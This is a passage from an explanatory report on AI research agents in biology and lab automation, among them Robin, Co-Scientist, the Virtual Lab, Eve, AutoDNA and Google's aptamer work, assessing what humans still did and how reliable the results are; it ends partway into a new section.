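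The Nature paper's stated reason explains why The AI Scientist could automate research from start to finish. Its experiments were programs that a language model could write and run. But that would also have been true in other computational fields. A team of materials scientists with the same language models could probably have automated small simulations in much the same way, and the first end-to-end system might then have written materials science papers.

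Public machine learning code gave the builders familiar programs to start from. It also made the field easier to automate, since experiments in 2024 were much more likely to run when the system started from a working template. By 2025, the second version of The AI Scientist could work without a template.

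## How do biology agents share the work with human scientists?

Given the name of a disease, FutureHouse's Robin proposes drugs that might treat it. People test the drugs on living cells and give Robin the measurements, which it analyses before proposing more drugs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues call this arrangement lab-in-the-loop in *Robin* (2025), meaning that software proposes and interprets the experiments while people carry them out.

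Google's Co-Scientist and the Virtual Lab, built by researchers at Stanford University and the research centre CZ Biohub, also leave the bench work to people. None of the three systems is end-to-end or writes up its findings as a paper. But they worked on blindness, cancer, liver disease and COVID-19, so people outside AI had reason to care about the results.

### From the name of a disease to 30 drugs

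Robin's first subject was dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. It threatens the sight of about 1.5 million Americans, and doctors have few treatments for it.

Robin combines three FutureHouse agents. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data. Before anyone touched a cell, the system went through four steps:

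1. It wrote general questions about the disease, used Crow to answer them from 151 papers, and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage.
2. For each mechanism, Crow wrote a report on how to test drugs against it in a dish of cells. A language model acting as judge compared the reports in pairs and ranked them.
3. Crow reviewed about 400 papers on the winning mechanism and on existing treatments, and Robin proposed 30 drugs to test.
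4. Falcon wrote a detailed report on each drug, and the judge ranked the drugs in the same way.

The winning mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive cells of the eye. This layer swallows and digests the worn-out material that the light-sensitive cells constantly shed, a process called phagocytosis. The process works less well with age, and worse still in people with the disease. Robin planned to find a drug that makes the epithelial cells swallow more.

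With ten reports, the judge could compare all 45 pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so Robin picked 300 at random. It then gave each drug a strength s such that the chance of drug i beating drug j is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

and looked for the strengths that best fit the results. A drug with strength 3 should beat a drug with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. This method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, can rank two drugs that never met, as long as other comparisons connect them.

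Experts also influenced how Robin's drug proposals were ranked. They compared pairs of proposals, and a language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge, another language model. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. When the judge saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The judge was more consistent than the experts but not necessarily better, because the test compared its choices with expert opinion rather than laboratory results.

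Robin could originally call its tools in any order, but it almost always used the same order. Ghareeb and colleagues therefore replaced this top-level planning with a fixed sequence of steps, which was more stable and easier to use.

### The choices people made at the bench

Robin outlines an experiment but does not write instructions precise enough for someone to follow. The team grew a standard line of human retinal cells until they covered the bottom of each well, then let them mature for another seven days. The test took four hours, one with the drug alone and three more after the team added something for the cells to engulf.

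Robin had suggested fluorescent fragments of light-sensitive cells, which are close to what the layer digests in the eye. The team used beads instead because of availability. The beads glow only in acid, such as in the compartment where a cell digests its food, so beads that stay outside the cell add little light. They are a sensible substitute, but a cell that takes in more beads will not necessarily clear more debris from a retina.

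Ghareeb and colleagues say the team tested the top five candidates in the first round, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as ten. The list of drugs in Ghareeb and colleagues' preprint fits ten better. It contains 21 compounds, which matches two rounds of ten candidates because one candidate was a pair of drugs.

The first round's hit was Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the drug switches on or off in the cells. The team ran that experiment and matched the raw sequences to the human genome, and Finch then compared the treated and untreated cells. ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, was about three times as active in the treated cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggest the pump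 as a possible new drug target.

Robin used the first round's results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Unlike the chemistry agent Coscientist, Robin changed its proposals in response to results from physical experiments.

Ghareeb and colleagues treat ripasudil's better score as evidence that Robin refines its hypotheses, but note that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. The team took concentrations from the literature, choosing the highest where it found several, and used five times as much ripasudil as Y-27632. Ripasudil may have scored better because it is a better drug or because the cells got more of it.

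People did part of the intellectual work in the Robin study. They chose how many drugs to test, what the cells would swallow and how much of each drug to use. They told Finch what kind of analysis to run, in prompts that experts had to write carefully to get reliable results. A person also decides when a candidate is good enough to end the cycle. Rodriques and colleagues therefore overstate Robin's share when they write that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

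### A 7.5-fold effect or a 1.75-fold effect?

Finch reported that ripasudil increased phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in cells that received only the solvent. A human scientist analysed the same experiment and found an increase to 1.75 times that level.

The measurements came from a flow cytometer, a machine that sends cells past lasers one at a time and records how much light each cell scatters and how brightly it glows. The raw data also include debris, dead cells, and clumps that the machine counts as single cells. Analysts remove these by drawing boundaries, called gates, on a plot and keeping only what falls inside. They then divide the average brightness of the remaining treated cells by that of the remaining untreated cells.

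Small choices about which data to keep can change this ratio a great deal. In an invented example, each well contains 1,000 cells, and cells that take in no beads have a brightness of zero.

| | Untreated | Treated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that swallowed beads, of 1,000 | 140 | 600 | 4.3 |
| Average brightness of those cells | 100 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Average brightness of all cells | 14 | 105 | 7.5 |

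An analyst who averages all the cells gets 7.5, while one who first discards cells without beads gets 1.75. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how much more the whole population swallowed, and the second measures how much more the cells with beads contained.

Different gates can also produce the gap even when the analysts are trying to measure the same thing. Suppose every untreated cell has a brightness of 100, while the treated well has 800 objects with a brightness of 175 and 200 with a brightness of 3,050. The average for the treated well is 750 if the gate includes the 200 bright objects and 175 if it doesn't, so the ratio is again either 7.5 or 1.75. The higher ratio is right if the bright objects are cells packed with beads, and the lower one is right if they are clumps.

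The preprint's main text does not explain the real gap. Finch used a clustering program to find the main group of cells, then drew further gates from plots. The human analysis was similar but also used cells without beads to remove background light, of which there was little. Simple subtraction of this background cannot explain why the human analysis produced the smaller ratio, because taking the same amount from both averages makes the ratio larger. With averages of 175 and 100, for example, subtracting 50 from each raises the ratio from 1.75 to 2.5. Differences in the gates, including one that discards dark cells, are a more likely cause, but this is a guess.

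Finch could reach different results from the same data and the same prompt, just as human scientists choose different gates. Robin can therefore start ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. For the gene experiment, Ghareeb and colleagues combined eight runs and looked for genes identified in more than half of them.

The runs are not independent, since they use the same model, the same prompt and much the same software. If ten runs were independent and each had a 20% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that six or more would make one would be below 1%. Agreement between the runs protects well against occasional mistakes but poorly against a mistake they all tend to make. Only an analysis by a person revealed the gap.

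Ripasudil increased uptake in both analyses, but the size of the increase differed. Until someone explains the difference, 1.75 is the safer figure to quote.

### What changed in the Nature version

Nature published the Robin paper in May 2026. Rodriques and colleagues summarise it in an update to their announcement but give no figure for ripasudil's effect. They mention a test in primary human retinal cells, which come from human tissue instead of a long-established laboratory line. This partly addresses the worry about the original experiment.

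The update gives more attention to a different drug, KL001, which Robin proposed as a way to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. As far as the team knows, nobody had suggested this mechanism before. KL001 was already on the preprint's list in 2025, so the update mainly changes the emphasis. KL001 is probably a more original idea than ripasudil, but nobody has ever given it to a person, whereas ripasudil has a safety record in the eye.

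Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reports that human analysts working on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. For ripasudil, they may have confirmed the direction of the effect even if the two figures for its size still differ.

### Co-Scientist and its tournament of ideas

Google's Co-Scientist does less of the loop than Robin did, concentrating on hypotheses and research plans. A scientist gives it a research goal, and a supervisor agent divides up the work. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes six other agents, all based on the company's Gemini model:

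- A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same idea.
- A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, and a ranking agent sets hypotheses against each other in simulated debates.
- An evolution agent combines and improves the winners, while a meta-review agent looks for lessons in the debates and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

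The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. An idea's rating rises when it wins a debate and falls when it loses, with a bigger change when the result is a surprise. On the usual scale, an idea rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the debates between them. The formula is the same as Robin's, but Elo updates the ratings after every debate, which suits a tournament that keeps adding new ideas.

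Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses, using web searches and databases of chemicals and proteins. These checks can catch a claim that contradicts published work, but they can't show that a new claim is true. A wrong idea can still win a debate if it is argued well, so the laboratory tests matter more than the ratings.

Co-Scientist proposed new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), it wrote proposals in the style of American grant applications, and oncologists reviewed them and selected which to test. Some of the drugs worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. These results reflect the oncologists' judgement as well as the system's, so a success rate would not show how good the system's unfiltered ideas are.

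The best evidence comes from a study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role in the disease of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein that make or read such changes. For comparison, one of the researchers reviewed the literature and chose two other targets.

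The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Blocking two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug for its third target failed and was toxic. The drugs for the researcher's two targets also failed, although drugs against one of those targets had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment.

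Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded, and neither of the human's two did. If the two successes had fallen at random among only five targets, both would have been in Co-Scientist's group three times in ten. The human side was also just one person, who co-authored the study along with several Google employees. The result shows that the system can suggest targets worth testing, but it is weak evidence that its suggestions are better than a specialist's.

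Before Co-Scientist was involved, people had also decided to look at epigenomic changes, developed the organoids, and engineered the cells to glow when they produced collagen, the main material of scar tissue. Co-Scientist recommended measuring gene activity in single cells to see how the drugs worked, and the team did this for more than 600,000 cells.

Google says the system also works outside biology, but both Nature papers present only biological data, according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026). The 2025 survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* credits the system with independently discovering how genes move between certain bacteria, which is also a biological result.

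### The Virtual Lab and its meetings

The Virtual Lab organises its agents like a research group. A person supplies the problem, and an agent that heads the group as principal investigator decides which specialists it needs. For a project on new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, this agent created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. Every project also has a critic agent that looks for errors.

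The agents hold group and one-to-one meetings, which take seconds or minutes and can run in parallel. James Zou of Stanford, one of the project's leaders, says in CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* that the critic was essential and reduced invented claims. Outside researchers Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in their commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, that groups of agents without specialist roles tended to repeat themselves and often failed to settle on a good plan.

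As Zou explains in Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), the agents chose to design nanobodies instead of full-sized antibodies because, they argued, smaller molecules are easier to model reliably on a computer. They picked a version of the problem that suited their tools, much as The AI Scientist's builders picked small networks.

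They then started from four known nanobodies and built a design process from existing programs. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, scored how plausible each mutation was. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would fit against the spike protein on the virus's surface, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. A weighted score combined the three results. Within a few days the agents had 92 candidates.

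John Pak's laboratory at CZ Biohub made the proteins in bacteria and tested them. More than 90% dissolved properly, a sign that the mutations had not ruined their structure. Two of the 92 nanobodies gained useful new binding. One bound two recent variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and still bound the original strain strongly. The other bound JN.1, which the nanobody it came from could not do, and bound the original strain better than that nanobody did.

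Two of the Virtual Lab's 92 proteins worked, a success rate of about 2%. That rate isn't comparable with the two out of three for Co-Scientist's liver targets, because Guan and colleagues tested known drugs, including some that other researchers had developed against those targets. The Virtual Lab's task was to find new proteins that would bind variants that had evolved to escape existing antibodies, and two working proteins are a useful result if making and testing 92 is affordable.

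CZ Biohub reports that people wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations, but this is a poor measure of their contribution. One sentence from a person set the problem, and another ruled out ideas that would be too expensive to test. People also gave the agents the software they asked for and did all the laboratory work, which the word count leaves out. Zou calls the project the first time autonomous agents have solved a challenging research problem "from start to finish", but the agents only designed the proteins on computers and did none of the laboratory work.

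### Who did what

The table compares the three with The AI Scientist. The Co-Scientist column describes the liver study.

| Stage | The AI Scientist | Robin | Co-Scientist | Virtual Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | System, within a topic people chose | System, for a disease people chose | System, for a question people chose | Agents, for a problem people chose |
| Plan | System | System wrote an outline, people settled the details | System suggested targets and methods, people settled the details | Agents planned the computer design, people the laboratory tests |
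| Physical work | None needed | People | People | People |
| Analysis | System | Finch, with prompts from experts and a human check | People | Agents scored the designs, people analysed the laboratory tests |
| Writing | System | People | System wrote the proposal, people the paper | People |
| Judgement of success | Automated reviewer, then people | People, from tests on cells | People, from tests on organoids | People, from binding tests |

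*The More You Automate, the Less You See* similarly compares Robin with several machine learning systems. It lists Robin as generating hypotheses but not writing papers, and marks its experiments as neither fully automated nor absent.

The AI Scientist automated more stages than any of the biology systems, but its most successful paper described a method that didn't help. Robin's result concerns a disease that causes blindness, and liver fibrosis kills about a million people a year. A modest finding about either disease could be worth more to outsiders than a complete paper about a small neural network.

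The comparison partly reflects different aims, since the builders of The AI Scientist could have chosen a practical problem in machine learning and didn't. But laboratory tests also gave the biology teams a check that an automated reviewer can't provide, because whether a nanobody binds to the virus doesn't depend on how persuasively the agents argued for it. The tests are still stand-ins for what patients need, as prediction error is a stand-in for a language model's usefulness. Getting cells to swallow beads may not preserve sight, and a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

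### Were the findings new, and will they help patients?

Ars Technica describes the hypotheses in both Nature papers as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Robin's hypothesis is a good example, since other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had proposed Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor, they found that the papers Robin drew on included one showing that the drug helps sluggish retinal cells engulf more material. After Y-27632 worked, a related drug that doctors already use in the eye was a natural next choice.

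FutureHouse replies that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that its team would have found it very hard to come up with the idea without the agents. It concedes that the idea was not a "move 37", the startling but brilliant move that the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. Andrew White, one of Robin's builders, told Tran that he took it as good news when people called the idea obvious, because it means they believe the result.

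Ghareeb and colleagues also make a stronger argument, that connections like this often go unnoticed for years. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010 but took another ten years to find that it protects hearing through the same mechanism. For ketamine, the team counts a lag of 22 years. If the literature contains useful combinations of known facts that no one has noticed, a system that finds them quickly is valuable even when each one looks obvious afterwards. One drug for one disease doesn't show how often Robin can do this. The team also generated hypotheses for ten other diseases, and testing those in the laboratory would give a better idea.

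None of these findings is a treatment yet. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two Nature papers, notes that both teams say their drug candidates need further preclinical tests and then clinical trials. Ripasudil's record in glaucoma patients should make a trial easier to start. But glaucoma drops act at the front of the eye, so researchers would also have to show that enough of the drug reaches the retina at the back. Kim and colleagues list open questions about the nanobodies, including whether they neutralise the virus, how long they last in the body, and whether they are safe. Guan and colleagues point out that many promising drugs for liver fibrosis have failed in trials.

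Generating ideas faster also creates more laboratory work. Pak says the Virtual Lab gave his team more to do because they had more ideas worth testing. Rodriques and colleagues went from the first concept of Robin to a submitted paper in only two and a half months, but each new round still required growing cells for more than a week and having someone free to test them. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both Nature papers call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative and unpublished results, which would help the agents avoid proposing experiments that have already failed elsewhere.

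## What changes when biology agents control laboratory robots?

People did the bench work for Robin. When robots do it instead, an agent can run thousands of biology experiments, repeat them and keep a detailed record of each. The agent still has to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react, and people still mix the solutions and restock the machines. Four projects from 2026 show how far this automation has progressed: an updated version of the robot scientist Eve, a protein-making project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the AutoDNA laboratory in Shanghai, and a pair of studies from Google.

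Google's work also shows a danger of fast experiments. Its agents spent a round designing DNA molecules whose scores kept improving, but mostly because the molecules stuck to things in general.

### What a robot needs

An agent doing machine learning research can rely on the computer to keep track of its files and report impossible commands. Somebody has to build equivalent tracking and error reporting for a laboratory bench before an agent can rely on them there.

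| Need | On a laboratory robot | When the experiment is a program |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Each manufacturer has its own | The same code runs on most computers |
| A record of contents | Software must track every liquid it moves | The computer lists and reads its own files |
| Checks before acting | A simulated run, because a mistake can ruin the materials | Often enough to run the code and read the error message |
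| Sensors | Cameras and instruments, which make errors of their own | The program outputs its numbers directly |
| Recovery from faults | Continue from a known state, or start again with fresh materials | Restart with the same files |

*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some centrifuges take a speed in revolutions per minute, while others take a force in multiples of gravity. The conversion depends on the rotor. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, a sample 10 centimetres from the centre experiences about 1,000 times gravity, and one at 15 centimetres about 1,500 times. An agent that copies the speed from one laboratory's instructions to another laboratory's machine can therefore run a different experiment without getting an error message.

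Google addresses the other four needs with VERID, which Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*. VERID maintains a digital twin, a software model of the bench that records where each plate is, what each well contains and how many clean pipette tips remain. Before the robot moves, VERID copies the twin and tries the agent's commands on the copy. In one test, an agent told the robot to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

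The simulation tracks volumes, positions and time, but it can't predict everything a liquid will do. In another test, the robot had to dilute dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. The commands passed the simulation, but for three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.5 per step, the last well would be about 24 times as concentrated as intended (2¹¹ / 1.5¹¹).

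The agent noticed the problem and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the video and saw that the tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

The digital twin was most useful when something broke. During measurements of four dyes, the connection failed on the last one. VERID had a record of what the robot had already done, so the agent continued from there without repeating the first three.

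Delley and colleagues used only food colouring and water in these tests. This made the experiments cheap and the errors easy to measure, but the tests don't show how well VERID would handle cells or enzymes.

### Eve goes back to yeast

The original Eve screened drugs. The new version tests hypotheses about yeast, as Adam did. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, and the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), identifies the robot as Eve. It works like this:

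1. Software searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of strains that tolerate lithium poorly.
2. A statistical model links the patterns to the amounts of amino acids in those strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that yeast with less arginine resists lithium less well.
3. A language model designs an experiment, such as adding arginine to yeast under lithium stress, and converts it into instructions for the machines.
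4. Robots grow the yeast with and without the amino acid and the stress. A mass spectrometer then measures the chemicals inside the cells.
5. Statistical software compares the growth curves and stores everything in a database.

The language model designed the experiments, but the hypotheses came from older methods of logic and statistics. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written rules could have replaced the model in some steps, though the rules would have taken longer to develop. In their tests, the language models struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes confused an increase with a decrease.

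The team tested nine hypotheses. In three, the added substance changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction; for example, arginine made caffeine more harmful. In another three the effect went the opposite way, and in the last three there was no clear effect. Each hypothesis also predicted that the substance would build up inside the cells. Both predictions were correct only for the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine.

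Three out of nine is a modest result, but the failures were informative. Glutamate was expected to make formic acid more harmful but made it less harmful. The software used the data from that experiment to look for other chemicals linked to resistance, and picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, which nobody had shown before, but it is also toxic on its own, so the size of the benefit is hard to interpret.

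This was the only hypothesis that completed a second cycle. The software checked the ninth hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, without running a new experiment, because the database already contained the necessary data.

### Thirty thousand ways to make a protein

Laboratories usually make proteins in living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break bacteria open and add DNA, salts and an energy source to the contents, which then make the protein in a tube. The cells don't have to be kept alive, but the mixture has many ingredients, and the best amount of each depends on the others.

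In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein that glows green. An instrument can measure the glow to determine how much protein a mixture has made. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. Software rejected any plate design with an impossible volume or a missing control. Ginkgo's robots in Boston then prepared the plates, left them for about 20 hours, measured the glow and returned the results.

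Over six months and six rounds, the robots tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (Scientific American reports two months and more than 36,000 mixtures.) The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The $422 covers the ingredients but not the robots or GPT-5. The mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

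GPT-5 and people both contributed to the result. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 pointed out that results from copies of the same mixture often had a spread of more than 40%. People then reformulated several stock solutions, which brought the typical spread down to 17%. Before the fourth round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the Stanford team's paper. Cost and yield improved sharply in that round, but because these changes were made together, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

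The robots also measured something slightly different from what the team wanted. The $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes, which people tested by hand in at least one round. The mixture behind that figure made 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' small wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells. Another mixture made 0.78 grams per litre in the small wells but cost $466 per gram in tubes. A search using only the robots' measurements could have ranked the more expensive mixture higher.

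### Eight days of DNA

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a wider range of equipment. It controls more than 20 kinds of instrument, according to Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and Nature published the work in November 2026.

A person types a request, and a planning agent assigns the work to other agents that search the literature, manage chemicals, design the procedure, write code and control the hardware. Because instruments use incompatible commands, the system reads each one's manual and reduces what the machine can do to a few simple services, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipetting machine. If an instrument is busy, the system can look for another that does the same job and adjust the code. With this scheduling, experiments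 running side by side took about a third of the usual time.

AutoDNA's clearest example of a research loop was making DNA with enzymes, which add one letter at a time. It varied the chemicals, concentrations and reaction times over several rounds to raise the yield without making each step too slow. It reached an average yield of 97.8% per step, about as good as published results from human experts. At that yield, only about a third of strands would be complete after 50 steps (0.978⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

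In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data as 78 strands of DNA, made the strands, read them back and recovered the data exactly. This took 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours, or about eight and a half days. The demonstration shows that an agent can keep a complicated laboratory running for that long, but not that it can do research for that long, because the aim was to carry out a process correctly rather than to test a hypothesis.

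### Google's misleading scores

In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), Google's agents looked for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into a shape that sticks to a particular protein. The team chose aptamers because they are quick to make and test. A company can synthesise about 1,000 designs at once without growing bacteria. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per design.

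One target was myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The team attached it to tiny magnetic beads, added the DNA, pulled the beads out with a magnet and washed them. A sequencing machine then read the strands that were still attached. If a strand's share of the DNA rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, its enrichment was fourfold.

Enrichment looks like a good automatic metric, but a strand can also stick to the bead, or to proteins in general. To find out, researchers need a control, a comparison that leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Here the main control was a set of beads with no protein on them. An invented example shows why it matters:

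| | Score with myoglobin | Score on bare beads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strand A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Strand B | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Strand B binds myoglobin, while strand A sticks to the beads. An agent given only the first column picks A, designs variants of it and keeps the stickiest ones. The score rises every round while the search moves further from a strand that binds myoglobin, and faster rounds speed this up. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because A sticks to the beads every time.

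Something similar happened in Google's second round.

| Result for myoglobin | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strands enriched at least twofold, before correction | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| New myoglobin designs that bound, after correction for bare beads | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Specificity, the share of binding that was on target | 75.0% | 19.1% | 72.4% |

The uncorrected figure nearly doubled in round 2, while the corrected one fell by almost two thirds. (The first row includes strands designed for other proteins, so the percentages in the first two rows are not directly comparable.)

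The agents had filled much of the pool with G-quadruplexes, compact folds that are common among published aptamers. Strands designed for other proteins served as a second control. In one comparison, 13.9% of these control strands bound to myoglobin, compared with 9.3% of the strands designed for it. That would be very odd if the strands were recognising myoglobin. An agent analysed the raw counts and found that 97% of the strands that bound to the wrong protein were G-quadruplexes, and that a strand's attraction to bare beads accounted for 63.5% of the variation in enrichment.

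For round 3, the agents required the bare-bead correction and moved most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes. Of the 549 new designs, 184 passed, including 37 of the 46 from one family of knotted folds.

Zhang (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system discovered its mistake after it added controls. But according to Cutts and colleagues, the experiment included bare beads from the start, and round 2 added another protein for comparison. The mistake therefore lay at least partly in how the agents used the data. Cutts and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict binding from uncorrected early results. It learned to favour the G-quadruplex pattern, and its predictions were worse than useless on later pools.

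Controls helped in the other projects too. Glutamate seemed to protect Eve's yeast from formic acid, but alanine, the control, had a much larger effect, so the protection was not specific to glutamate. In a VERID test, one of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver 28% to 47% too little dye. The agent had kept that channel's tip dry while the other seven mixed the dye. When it kept a different tip dry, the apparent fault moved to that tip's channel. The suspect channel was fine. The other tips were carrying extra dye on their inner walls.

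### How good is the evidence for the new aptamers?

The evidence is better for thrombin, a blood-clotting protein and the agents' other target. Four published thrombin aptamers, which served as positive controls, bound to it in the same test, showing that the test could detect a real binder. The team also tested eight of its own thrombin designs one at a time. Six bound, and the four strongest were based on known aptamers. For myoglobin, all four published aptamers failed the test, and the team tested none of its own designs individually.

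None of 53 random strands passed, which suggests that the 33.5% pass rate in round 3 was better than chance. But the 3.7% pass rate in round 2 may have been no better than chance, because if 3.7% of random strands could pass, a sample of 53 would still contain no passes about 14% of the time.

Cutts and colleagues also ran no control in which agents designed strands without seeing the results, or in which a simpler search program used the same data. They used Co-Scientist to design the first round and a specialised system for the other two. The results show that corrected laboratory data and a redesign were followed by many more hits, but not how much the agents' reasoning added. Cutts and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are still needed.

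Although Zhang describes a closed loop on liquid-handling robots, people did the bench work in the aptamer study. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents this study and VERID as building blocks for autonomous laboratories. In these two papers, robots handled dye but did none of the biological work. Cutts and colleagues think robots could take over their three bench steps, and the agents suggested automating the bead washing.

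### Which advantages of computing do robots bring?

| Project | Cycles | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Updated Eve | One, plus a follow-up on formic acid | Prepared solutions, moved some plates, carried files between machines, reviewed safety |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Six | Prepared and loaded ingredients, improved the process, tested some mixtures by hand |
| AutoDNA | Several for DNA synthesis | Cleared waste and refilled supplies during the storage run |
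| Google, aptamers | Three | Ran the binding tests and the sequencing |
| Google, VERID | Up to four in the longest dye test | Found the cause of one fault and decided which others to fix |

Robots can run unattended for long periods, though not as long as a computer can. Over eight days, AutoDNA needed people mainly to handle waste and supplies. The A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders in California, also runs overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container can stop it, and a graduate student who gets the alert in bed then tries to fix the problem remotely.

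Robots also make it easier to repeat an experiment, but the results vary between copies. Ginkgo's plates had a 17% spread, so the average of four copies is uncertain by about 8.5% (17% / √4). Four copies of each mixture are therefore too few to reliably tell apart two mixtures that differ by 5%. By contrast, a program rerun with the same data and random starting values usually gives almost the same answer.

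Robots come closest to computers in record-keeping. VERID links each line of code to the robot's movements and to video from the same moment, far more than most people record in a laboratory notebook. Such records can save an experiment, as Eve's ninth hypothesis shows, but they don't guarantee that an agent will learn. In VERID's longest dye test, an agent had to work out the contents of four mixtures from camera images, and its error score rose from 247 to 307 over four cycles. A later agent, which inherited the first agent's notes, reached 58 on another set of mixtures. Agents that had only one cycle did slightly worse with notes than without them.

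Robots do much less to reduce waiting. Ginkgo's reactions took about 20 hours, but a round took a month on average, probably because of preparation, queues and changes to the process. Google's ten-day rounds included the time to make and deliver the DNA. By the earlier cycle-time formula, cutting the agent's thinking from ten hours to one would shorten a ten-day round by less than 4%. Robots do allow more experiments per round, which helps most when the agent has thousands of reasonable things to try at once.

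Supplies also limit the search. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have made protein synthesis cheaper, but the team could not buy most of them. A machine learning agent can usually download another software library in seconds.

The biology robots in these projects can use only a narrow range of methods. They mostly move small amounts of liquid between containers, keep them at a set temperature and measure the results. Eve's builders restricted its hypotheses to things their equipment could change or measure. A robot built for yeast experiments can't run experiments on mice, while a language model can switch from studying image generators to studying small language models by writing another program.

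Standard commands would make it easier to add instruments and move experiments between laboratories. James Zou, who helped lead the Virtual Lab, argues in a commentary on AutoDNA that every autonomous laboratory could become a separate engineering project without such commands.

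## Does the early focus show that machine learning research is easier to automate?

The early focus is only weak evidence that machine learning research is easier to automate, because The AI Scientist's developers came from that field and would probably have started there anyway. Agents' later work in other fields is better evidence. They now carry out much of the research in biology and physics too, provided the experiments run on a computer. Agents can still run machine learning experiments that are slow and expensive, but they spend most of their time waiting. In every field, they are better at producing results than at explaining them or judging whether they matter.

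### Three explanations and what they predict

Someone who calls machine learning research easier to automate could mean any of these:

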